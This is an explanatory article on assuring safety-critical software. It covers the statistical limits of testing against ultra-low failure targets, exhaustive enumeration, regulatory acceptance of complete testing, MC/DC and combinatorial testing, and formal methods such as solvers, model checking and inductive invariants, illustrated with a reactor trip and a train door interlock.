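# Exhaustive Enumeration and Mathematical Proof as Assurance for Safety-Critical Software and Neural Networks

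## Why can ordinary testing not show that critical software is safe enough?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals and nuclear reactor shutdown systems, many of which now rely on software. Before such a system enters service, its developers need to provide assurance, meaning evidence and argument that the system is safe enough for its use. Much of the evidence for ordinary software comes from testing, but the failure rates required of the most critical software are so low that no feasible amount of testing would reveal whether a system meets them. Two other methods, running the software on every possible input and proving a theorem about its behaviour, aim to cover all cases instead of a sample.

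### The basic terms in one example

A reactor trip is the part of a nuclear plant's protection system that shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. The software in a very simple trip might read a temperature and a pressure, each as a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and be required to order a shutdown whenever either number is above its limit. That requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what a component must or must not do. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses a specification as a pair of conditions, where every input that meets the first must produce an output that meets the second. For the trip, the input condition is that at least one reading exceeds its limit, and the output condition is that the software orders a shutdown. A real trip would also need a specification against needless shutdowns, and would have to cope with timing and broken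 sensors.

An engineer runs a test by giving the software one pair of readings and comparing the answer with the specification. Simulation connects the software to a computer model of the reactor and runs the two together, for example through a loss of cooling that unfolds over several minutes. Exhaustive enumeration runs the component on every input in a finite set and checks each result. Here the set has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 pairs, which is little work for a computer. If the software stored earlier readings, the enumeration would also have to cover its internal states. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a model of the software meets its specification in every case covered. A program checks the argument step by step, without running the software.

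Now suppose the plant's owner replaces the temperature sensor with a neural network that estimates the temperature from a thermal camera. The network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from fitting it to data, not from a programmer. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the security certification of products, calls such behaviour "a learned function, not a list". Engineers discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance.

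### How rarely may a critical system fail?

The best-known safety target comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It requires each such condition to be "extremely improbable", which means an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour.

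The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. When they carried this standard into their general requirements, they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The figure looks less extreme across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate the probability of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

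The FAA applies the number only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and meeting it does not excuse a design in which one failure would be catastrophic. For errors in complex systems, including their software, the agency accepts development assurance instead, noting that exhaustive testing of such systems may be impossible or impractical. Development assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

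Other industries have set targets at least as strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a safety-critical processor on urban trains. A reactor trip system sits idle until the plant gets into trouble, so engineers count its failures per demand, meaning per occasion on which it has to act. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after 20 years, gives a required failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear station, and 10⁻⁹ for that of the UK EPR, a newer reactor design.

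### How long would a test have to run?

Butler and Finelli, then both at NASA, set out a simple model of software failure in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is (1 − p)^(KT). This is very nearly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

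Suppose the program runs for T hours and nothing goes wrong. A program with a high failure rate would probably have failed in that time, so the quiet run counts against high rates. To make this exact, choose a confidence level C, such as 0.99, and find the rate that would have produced at least one failure with probability C:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C, and so λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

After T hours of testing without a failure, the tester can state with confidence C that the program's failure rate is below −ln(1 − C)/T, because a program with a rate at or above that bound would have failed during the test with probability at least C. At 99% confidence, the numerator is about 4.6, so showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or some 525,000 years.

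| Failure rate to show | Failure-free running at 95% confidence | Failure-free running at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the test, but a thousand copies would still need to run for 525 years each. A single failure raises the total time needed for 99% confidence from 4.6 billion to about 6.6 billion hours. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the test conditions match real service, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the tester recognises every wrong answer.

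The same formula works for demands instead of hours. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without failure, which testers of a reactor trip could manage. Showing 10⁻⁷ takes 46 million. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow designers to assume a probability lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower one had to rely on separate safety mechanisms to reach it.

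### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli examined the obvious solutions, using the example of a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

Developers repair software when it fails, and statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that predict the failure rate after the latest repair from the history of earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their example system needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would reach it after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about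 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a fault that causes failures less often. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, is that an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard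 for the others. Voting may still make a system safer, but to show that the system is safe enough, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. In their example, a system that receives one input a day, but that testers can run at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control system handles ten inputs a second or more, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Cheaper computing has since widened the exception, and some simulation techniques make rare failures appear sooner. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that very long test runs on emulated hardware had become feasible, but added that doubt then moves to the test equipment and to whatever judges the answers right or wrong. They also denied having set a fixed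 numerical limit on what testing can show, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

### Does other evidence count?

One objection to the calculation above is that it ignores what engineers know about a new flight-control program before they test it. The developers followed a process, reviewers read the code, and similar programs may have worked well for years.

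Littlewood and Strigini answered the objection with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An assessor with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. A strong prior belief improves the odds, but to claim even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the assessor must have more or less believed in the million beforehand. A good record with a development method is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the estimated chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure.

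A stronger version of the objection came later, with Littlewood and Strigini among its authors. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that good development practice makes assessors more confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let f be the probability that it has none, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have some. The probability of surviving n flights is then

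f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first is constant, so with f = 0.99 the chance of never failing is at least 0.99 however long the fleet flies. The second term still matters if the software contains a fault. For that case, Rushby and colleagues build up experience in stages. Flight tests support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, those six months support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. They offer this as an explanation of how certification already works in commercial aviation.

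The argument is mathematically sound, but it needs a believable value for f. DO-178C, the avionics software standard, sets 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical software, and 26 for Level D, the lowest level that has any. Rushby and colleagues could only propose ways of finding out what probability such a list justifies. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence that recommended practices work. More recent research aims to reduce what the assessor must specify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of a few ranges, and the calculation takes the worst case consistent with those statements and the test results. But the assessor still needs some prior confidence. *Demonstrating Software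 Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that an assessor who starts with too little can end up less confident after a long run without failures, once the analysis allows for tests that are not independent.

So the reply is partly right. Prior evidence can support a claim that testing cannot, but it has to be evidence that dangerous faults are absent, and a record of good practice is only indirect evidence of that.

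### Sampled cases and all cases

Ordinary testing tries only a sample of inputs, so correct results show that the software probably fails rarely on inputs drawn in the same way. Enumeration and proof can show that the output meets the specification for every input in a stated set. Suppose the reactor trip gives the wrong answer for exactly one of its 1,048,576 pairs of readings. Enumeration will find the error, but a tester who tries 46,000 pairs at random will miss it about 96 times in 100 and can still correctly report a low failure rate.

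A claim about every input in a set holds however often each input occurs in service, so it needs no assumption about operating conditions within the set. It does not cover inputs outside the set or anything the specification omits. Littlewood and Strigini also warned in 1993 that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the real product.

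A single counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the specification, is enough to refute a claim about all cases. For the trip, it would be a pair of readings above the limit that produces no shutdown. A counterexample gives developers a specific failure to fix, but it shows only that failure is possible, not how often it will happen. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) centres on this distinction and covers estimating failure rates with explicit confidence bounds.

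A verifier is a program that tries to settle claims about all cases. It is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. Unsoundness is the worse defect for safety, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous system, while an incomplete one at worst leaves the engineer without an answer. Running the reactor trip on all 1,048,576 pairs is sound and complete, as long as the program that checks each answer is correct.

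## When can every possible input be checked, and what does that guarantee?

Exhaustive enumeration is practical when a component has few enough possible inputs, or combinations of input and internal state, for a computer to run them all. The reactor trip, with its two 10-bit readings, is easily small enough. Most software has too many cases, because each extra bit of input doubles the number. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft accept complete testing for very simple devices. For everything else, engineers test a carefully chosen subset of the inputs.

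### How fast the number of cases grows

A component that reads n bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. One processor core can run a short function perhaps a hundred million times a second, and a machine with several cores can run it a billion times.

| Input | Number of cases | Time at 10⁸ cases per second | Time at 10⁹ cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 10-bit readings | 2²⁰ ≈ 1.0 million | 0.01 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
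| One 32-bit number | 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion | 43 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5,850 years | 585 years |
| Three 32-bit numbers | 2⁹⁶ ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 25 trillion years | 2.5 trillion years |

More hardware only slightly increases the size of input that can be checked exhaustively. A million machines, each checking a billion cases a second, would take about five hours to check every combination of two 32-bit numbers and 2.5 million years to check every combination of three.

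Good design can reduce the time needed to check every input more than faster hardware can. If two 32-bit inputs pass through separate functions whose results never affect each other, an engineer can check each function alone, which takes 8.6 billion runs instead of 2⁶⁴. Rounding a sensor reading to 10 bits before it reaches the software also reduces the number of runs.

### Components with memory

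A controller with ten on-off inputs can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different input combinations in one cycle. Over ten cycles it can receive 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different sequences, and a controller with memory might respond differently to each. But if its memory holds only 20 bits, it has 2²⁰ possible internal states, and so only 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) pairs of state and input combination. A computer that tests 10⁸ pairs per second can test them all in about 11 seconds.

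Enumerating the pairs can replace enumerating the histories because the past affects the controller only through its memory. If two histories leave the same 20 bits in memory, the controller will behave identically after both.

Suppose the reactor trip must ignore brief electrical noise, so its designers require a shutdown only when three temperature readings in a row exceed the limit. The software keeps a count from 0 to 3 in two bits of memory. With four counts and 1,024 possible readings, there are 4,096 pairs of count and reading. For each pair, the engineer checks that a high reading raises the count by one (or leaves it at 3), that any other reading returns it to 0, and that the software orders a shutdown exactly when the new count is 3. Since the count starts at 0 and the enumeration shows that every step updates it correctly, it follows by induction that the count always equals the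 current number of high readings in a row, up to three. The software therefore orders a shutdown at the right moments in every sequence of readings, however long.

To work this way, the tester must be able to put the component into any chosen state and read the state that follows. *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes equipment that could do this for a digital pressure sensor. A debugger connected to the chip's debugging port fed in test values and read out internal variables while the software ran. Without such access, the tester has to find a sequence of inputs that leads to each state. Setting states directly can cause false alarms, however, since a failure from a state that the component can never reach does no harm.

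Twenty bits is very little memory. One kilobyte holds 8,192 bits, which allow 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Computer scientists call this growth in the number of states "state explosion". One response to it is model checking, which automatically searches the states that a system can reach.

### From the test bench to service

If every case passes, the engineer knows the component met its specification on every input in the set under the test conditions. Applying that result to the component in service requires several assumptions.

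Running a program on a billion inputs is of little use without a way to tell whether each output is correct. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as the most glaring difficulty they face. At this scale a second program has to check the outputs, and it may contain the same mistakes as the program under test. Sometimes the checker can be much simpler. For example, to check that r is the whole-number square root of x, it only has to confirm that r² ≤ x < (r + 1)².

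The set of cases must also include everything that can affect the result. If a function reads a stored calibration value or a number left over from an earlier call, running it on all its listed inputs covers only one setting of that hidden state.

Timing is a separate matter. Elks and colleagues point out that a real-time device can upset the plant it controls by responding too early or too late, even when the value it sends is correct. A circuit's speed varies with temperature, supply voltage and small differences in manufacture. In *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), the FAA therefore tells applicants to verify timing across all these variations. For digital circuits, they may use static timing analysis, which calculates signal delays without running any cases.

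The installed device must also behave like the tested one. Enumeration on a desktop computer shows what the program does on that computer, but a different compiler or processor may round numbers differently.

An enumeration checks only the inputs it runs, not the values between them. The reactor trip's software has no values in between, because a converter turns the sensor's voltage into one of 1,024 whole numbers and the software receives nothing else. The gaps matter when the engineer chooses which points to run. If a function accepts fractional temperatures and the engineer runs it at every tenth of a degree, correct answers at 300.1 and 300.2 do not prove that the answer at 300.15 is correct. Proving that would take a separate argument that the function cannot change much between those points.

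### Where regulators accept complete testing

Nuclear plants have several redundant protection channels, so that one can fail without harm. If all of them run identical software, a single design error can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2012), guidance for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff who review digital systems, gave developers two ways to remove such failures from further consideration. They could build the channels from sufficiently different systems, or they could make the system simple enough to test "every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states" and verify every output. The document called such a system "100% tested".

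NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the ninth revision, keeps complete testing as an option and sets out detailed criteria. Testers must cover:

- every combination and sequence of inputs, except unused inputs that the system can force to a safe state;
- the whole operating range of analogue inputs, and defined conditions above and below it;
- every logic path that the device can execute, and every transition between its functional states.

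They must compare all outputs with expected results fixed in advance, take account of false activations, and test a system that accurately represents the one to be installed. These criteria match most of the assumptions above. Taken literally, however, they cannot be met, because a device can run for any number of cycles and an analogue range contains infinitely many values. A developer could make the task finite by enumerating state-input pairs and treating the converter's output as the input, but would have to persuade the reviewers that this is enough.

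NRC acknowledges that only a few relatively simple digital control systems can be fully tested, and Elks and colleagues wrote that exhaustive testing had never proved practical for a typical instrument. NRC reviewers accepted it for one small part of the US version of the EPR reactor, the priority modules, which choose between competing commands to plant equipment. Because the developer committed to testing every combination of inputs to these modules, the reviewers did not require the developer to analyse a common software failure in them. Complete testing does not remove errors in the requirements, and NRC noted in 2012 that some supposed software errors come from requirements that misrepresent the plant.

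Aviation has a looser version of the same idea. DO-254, the industry standard for airborne electronic hardware, distinguishes simple devices from complex ones and requires much less documentation for the simple ones. The FAA allows an applicant to call a custom chip simple only if tests and analyses together can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". The assessment covers the number of functions, interfaces, clocks and internal states, and whether the chip's parts are independent. A device made entirely of simple parts may still count as complex. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* uses the same criterion. Because analysis can replace some of the tests, a chip can count as simple even if no one has tested every case.

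### MC/DC: testing each condition's effect

Aviation software standards specify how thoroughly tests must exercise a program's decisions. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do next, based on one or more conditions that are each true or false. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of values, and *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) describes testing them all as impractical except in the simplest cases. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, instead requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for Level A software. According to a NASA tutorial (Hayhurst, 2001), this means the tests must use every entry and exit point, produce every outcome of every decision, make every condition take both values, and show that each condition can independently change its decision's outcome.

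Suppose the reactor trip has a switch that lets staff disable it for maintenance. The trip should order a shutdown if it is enabled and either the temperature or the pressure is too high. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to achieve MC/DC.

| Test | Temperature too high | Pressure too high | Trip enabled | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | shut down |
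| 2 | no | no | yes | keep running |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | shut down |
| 4 | yes | no | no | keep running |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in temperature and lead to different decisions, so temperature independently affects the decision. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for pressure, and tests 1 and 4 for the switch.

In this strict form of MC/DC, each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition. The pairs can share tests, but they cannot form a loop, because returning to the first test would mean changing some condition a second time. Without a loop, n pairs must include at least n + 1 different tests. A decision with 20 conditions therefore needs at least 21 tests, while checking every combination would take 1,048,576.

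The smaller set of tests can miss errors. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one reading is too high" where the specification requires "at least one". All four tests pass and still achieve full MC/DC, but the software will not shut the reactor down when temperature and pressure are both too high.

A developer might still catch this error, because the standard bases tests on the requirements, and one of those tests might set both readings high. Hayhurst stresses that coverage measures testing and is not a method of testing. It can expose code that no requirement-based test has exercised, which may do things nobody asked for, but it cannot reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. NASA's software handbook advises developers to first rewrite requirements to avoid combined conditions where they can.

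### Combinatorial testing

Combinatorial testing bases its tests on a program's inputs instead of its code. It relies on the observation that most failures depend on only a few input values. For example, a program might fail only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, whatever its other inputs are. A "t-way" test set includes every combination of values for every group of t inputs.

Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST produced much of the evidence and many of the tools for combinatorial testing. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a system with 34 on-off switches, which has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible settings. If no failure depends on more than three switches, 33 tests are enough, and if none depends on more than four, 85 are enough.

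So few tests suffice because each one sets all 34 switches and so covers one combination for every group of three. There are 5,984 such groups with eight combinations each, or 47,872 in total, and a single test covers 5,984 of them. In general, as NIST explains, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n for n inputs with v values each, where t is the group size. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as inputs are added, but much faster as the number of values or the group size increases.

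Whether the saving matters depends on how long each test takes. At 10⁸ tests a second, checking all 17 billion settings takes less than three minutes, so there is no reason to leave any out. If a tester has to reset a physical device and each test takes a second, checking every setting takes about 545 years, while 85 tests take about a minute and a half.

The case for testing small groups of inputs rests on failure data. NIST reports that in a NASA database application, a single input value triggered 67% of the failures, while combinations of up to two values accounted for 93% and up to three for 98%. In the other applications that NIST researchers studied, combinations of up to four to six values accounted for all the failures. Kuhn writes in *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables. According to *Combinatorial testing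 for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024), combinatorial testing uses 20 to 700 times fewer tests and achieves fault detection close to that of exhaustive testing.

This is good evidence that combinatorial testing finds most faults with relatively few tests, but weaker evidence that none remain. The data come from failures that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. A failure that needs seven unusual values at once would be rare in service and might never be recorded. NIST calls the results "not conclusive".

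The method also depends on the choice of values. An input with thousands of possible values makes vᵗ enormous, so testers replace its range with a few representatives, usually including values on and around the limits where programmers often make mistakes. In the reactor trip example with a single faulty pair of readings, if the tester picks ten values for each reading, a complete two-way test set has only 100 pairs and will miss the error unless both faulty values are among those chosen.

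Elks and colleagues tried combinatorial testing on their pressure sensor as a substitute for the NRC's complete testing. Two-way tests of a function that filters the readings exposed cases where it returned infinity or NaN (not a number), and they judged the method promising. Their argument that it could match exhaustive testing assumes that the representative values are well chosen and that no failure involves more inputs than the tests combine.

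### Bounded exhaustive testing

Some programs accept inputs of any size, such as lists or diagrams, so it is impossible to test them all. Bounded exhaustive testing instead tests every valid input up to a chosen size. It relies on computer scientist Daniel Jackson's "small scope hypothesis" that any given fault is likely to show up on some small input.

Coppit, Yang and colleagues, in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (2005), tried the method on Galileo, a program in limited use at NASA for estimating the reliability of complex systems. Galileo reads a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to make a system fail. The researchers ran it on all of the roughly 250,000 trees with up to five events and no added constraints, which took about a week. Testing trees with up to six events would have taken 355 years, because the program that supplied the expected answers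 needed two minutes for each tree.

The study found eight faults in Galileo, as well as three in the specification and three in the program that supplied the answers. In one case, Galileo treated a set of spare parts as having failed while one part still worked, which made the system look less reliable than it was. The fault appeared only when a tree combined two unusual features, and nobody had noticed it in earlier testing.

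One of the specification faults shows how a judging program can mislead. Galileo's main solver and the judging program gave the same answer, but a second solver inside Galileo, which used a different mathematical method, gave another. Experts checked both answers by hand and found each correct for its own method. After a weekend's work, one of them found that the published argument for the two methods' equivalence applied only when the failure probabilities were small. The specification had omitted that condition, so Galileo and the judging program had both accepted an input that they should have rejected. Comparing the main solver with the judging program would not have revealed the problem, however many tests were run.

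Bounded exhaustive testing guarantees nothing about inputs above the size limit, and someone could always construct a fault that appears only there. It also can't estimate how often a program will fail in service, because small inputs are not representative of those that users supply. Coppit and colleagues wrote that their tests of Galileo had left them less convinced than they wanted to be that it was correct for all inputs.

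## How does a proof cover more cases than anyone could run?

A proof can cover an unlimited number of cases because it relies on something they all share, such as a rule of arithmetic or a condition that every step of a program preserves. Computers can now do much of this reasoning automatically. The main techniques differ in how much a person has to supply, which properties they can handle and what happens when they fail.

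### The midpoint of two numbers

Many programs compute the midpoint of two whole numbers, rounded down. Binary search, for example, finds a target in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry of the part that might still contain it. The obvious formula is (a + b)/2, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. An unsigned w-bit number runs from 0 to 2ʷ − 1, and when a sum is too large to fit, the hardware drops the top bit, which subtracts 2ʷ. With eight bits, the largest number is 255, so the sum of 100 and 200 becomes 300 − 256 = 44, and the program returns 22 instead of 150.

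An engineer can test the formula on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers in less than a millisecond. It fails on exactly the 32,640 pairs whose sum is 256 or more.

The usual repair is to compute a + (b − a)/2, where a is no greater than b. At eight bits, enumeration finds no failure among the 32,896 pairs that meet this condition, but the result applies only to eight bits. At 32 bits, checking every such pair would take centuries. A two-line proof covers every width at once, with ⌊ ⌋ standing for rounding down:

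1. Since 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the difference b − a is between 0 and b, and adding half of it to a gives at most b, so every intermediate result fits in w bits.
2. The result is therefore a + ⌊(b − a)/2⌋ = ⌊(2a + b − a)/2⌋ = ⌊(a + b)/2⌋.

Neither line depends on the value of w. The proof also shows where the repair needs a ≤ b. If a is 10 and b is 4, the subtraction wraps round to 250 and the program returns 135 instead of 7.

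A proof can still go wrong if it describes the machine incorrectly. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that a binary search in Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contained the faulty midpoint formula, although Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. The proof assumed that the formula computes the average of two numbers, which is true of mathematical integers but not always of 32-bit ones. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same fault for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote. One of Bloch's suggested fixes, for the language C, also relied on an addition whose result the C standard leaves undefined when it overflows. Bloch concluded that programmers must test programs as well as prove them correct.

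### Solvers

A solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. To use one for verification, an engineer describes a failure as constraints and checks whether any input satisfies them. In *Documentation SBV Examples BitPrecise BrokenSearch*, Erkok used a solver to check whether the sum in the broken midpoint formula could overflow at 32 bits, and it found that the pair 1,073,741,824 and 1,073,742,336 causes an overflow. If the solver instead reports that the constraints have no solution, that proves no pair at that width can cause the failure.

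The solver represents each number as 32 true-or-false variables and the addition as the logic of an adding circuit. It then guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it records which values caused it and never tries that combination again. If only three of the 64 variables caused the contradiction, this rules out 2⁶¹ pairs without the solver having to try them one by one.

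Symbolic execution extends the idea to whole programs. The University of Washington course notes *Practice* apply it to a function that should return the absolute value of x, by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The tool runs the function on a symbol instead of a number and splits into two paths at the "if". On each path, the solver checks whether the result can be negative. It finds −2,147,483,648, the only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs for which the function is wrong. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so negating this input overflows and gives the same negative number.

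The engineer supplies only the program and the specification. For arithmetic at a fixed width, the method is sound and complete, but it may take too long. No known algorithm is fast on every set of constraints, and each branch in a program can double the number of paths. Solvers are also complex programs, and they have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in a popular solver could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

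### Model checking

A controller may run for years, so its specification has to cover every sequence of events. Suppose a train has an interlock that follows these rules:

| Event | When the interlock allows it |
|---|---|
| A door opens | The door is unlocked |
| A door closes | Always |
| A door locks | The door is closed |
| A door unlocks | The train is stopped |
| The train starts | Every door is locked |
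| The train stops | Always |

The train begins at rest with its doors closed and unlocked. The specification is that it never moves with a door open.

The simplest model checkers explicitly search a system model. The search starts from the initial state, applies every allowed event, adds any new states to a list and repeats until no new ones appear. With one door, it finds four states: the train can be moving with the door locked, or stopped with the door open, locked, or closed but unlocked. None violates the specification, so no run of the model can violate it, however long. If the search had found a violation, the events leading to it would be the counterexample.

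*Model Checking*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes the method they introduced in the early 1980s. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. This lets them also require that something good eventually happens, for example that every locked door opens.

The main obstacle is state explosion. A system of n components with k states each can have kⁿ states. Each train door is open or closed and locked or unlocked, so 40 doors have 4⁴⁰ combinations. The train's own two states double that to 2.4 × 10²⁴. The interlock makes most of these unreachable, but 3⁴⁰ + 1, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, remain. Visiting them all at a billion a second would take 385 years. In their 2009 lecture, Clarke and colleagues suggested explicit search for systems with about a million states.

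Symbolic model checking describes whole sets of states with formulas. All 1.2 × 10¹⁹ reachable states of the 40-door train fit one short description: either the train is stopped and every locked door is closed, or the train is moving and every door is locked and closed. The tool starts with a formula for the initial state, repeatedly works out which states one more event can reach, and stops when the formula no longer changes. In 1987 Ken McMillan began storing such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit after another in a fixed order and share any identical parts. Clarke and colleagues report that this made it possible to check examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and that later refinements raised this to more than 10¹²⁰. The diagrams stay small only when the states follow a regular pattern. For the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, the diagram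 grows exponentially with n, whatever order the bits are tested in.

Bounded model checking uses a solver to look for violations within a fixed number of steps. In one case that Clarke and colleagues cite, a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells and 9,499 inputs produced a formula with four million variables, and the solver found the shortest failure, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If the solver finds no failure, a longer run could still contain one. Suppose the designer of the 40-door train had forgotten the rule about unlocking. To reach a violation, all 40 doors must lock, the train must start, and one door must unlock and open. That takes 43 events, so a search limited to 42 would miss it.

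A bounded search becomes a proof once its depth reaches the longest of the shortest routes between any two states of the system, because if a violation exists, one can be found within that many steps. This length is usually hard to compute, but a sufficient depth is easier to find for programs whose loops have a natural limit. One example, from University of Washington notes, is a loop that adds up the whole numbers below n. A search to depth 5 covers only values of n up to 5, so it is a proof only if the program never receives a larger n. The tool can confirm that the search is complete by showing that no run goes round the loop a sixth time.

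All these searches are automatic once someone supplies a model and a specification. Explicit and symbolic search are sound and complete for finite models, but they can run out of time or memory. Clarke and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid state explosion in every case if a standard conjecture about computational complexity holds.

Engineers therefore often check a simplified model that leaves out details but still allows everything the full model can do. If the simplified model never reaches a dangerous state, neither does the full one. A counterexample may be spurious, however, because the simplified model allows runs that the full one does not. If it is, the tool restores enough detail to exclude that run and checks again. The full model also has to match the real system, which Sifakis describes as fairly easy to ensure for circuits, harder for software, and an unsolved problem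 for systems that combine the two.

### Induction on an invariant

Induction can prove the interlock safe for any number of doors. It requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every event preserves. The invariant therefore holds after one event, then after two, and so on for any number of events.

The specification, that no door is open while the train moves, is too weak to prove by induction on its own. Suppose the train is moving with a door closed but unlocked. This state meets the specification, but the rules allow the door to open, and the next state violates it. The train can never reach the first state, but the specification alone does not exclude it. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) makes the same distinction between a property that always holds and an inductive invariant, which each step must also preserve.

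A stronger invariant solves the problem:

- if the train is moving, every door is locked;
- every locked door is closed.

Together these conditions imply the specification. Both hold at the start, when the train is at rest and no door is locked. Opening or closing a door doesn't change the locks or the train's motion, so the first condition still holds. The second also holds, because only an unlocked door can open. A door locks only when it is closed and unlocks only when the train is stopped. The train starts only when every door is locked, and stopping it cannot break either condition.

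Each event affects only the train or a single door, so the argument is the same length for 40 doors as for one. It requires checking six kinds of event instead of 10¹⁹ states. For a fixed number of doors, a solver can do all these checks automatically.

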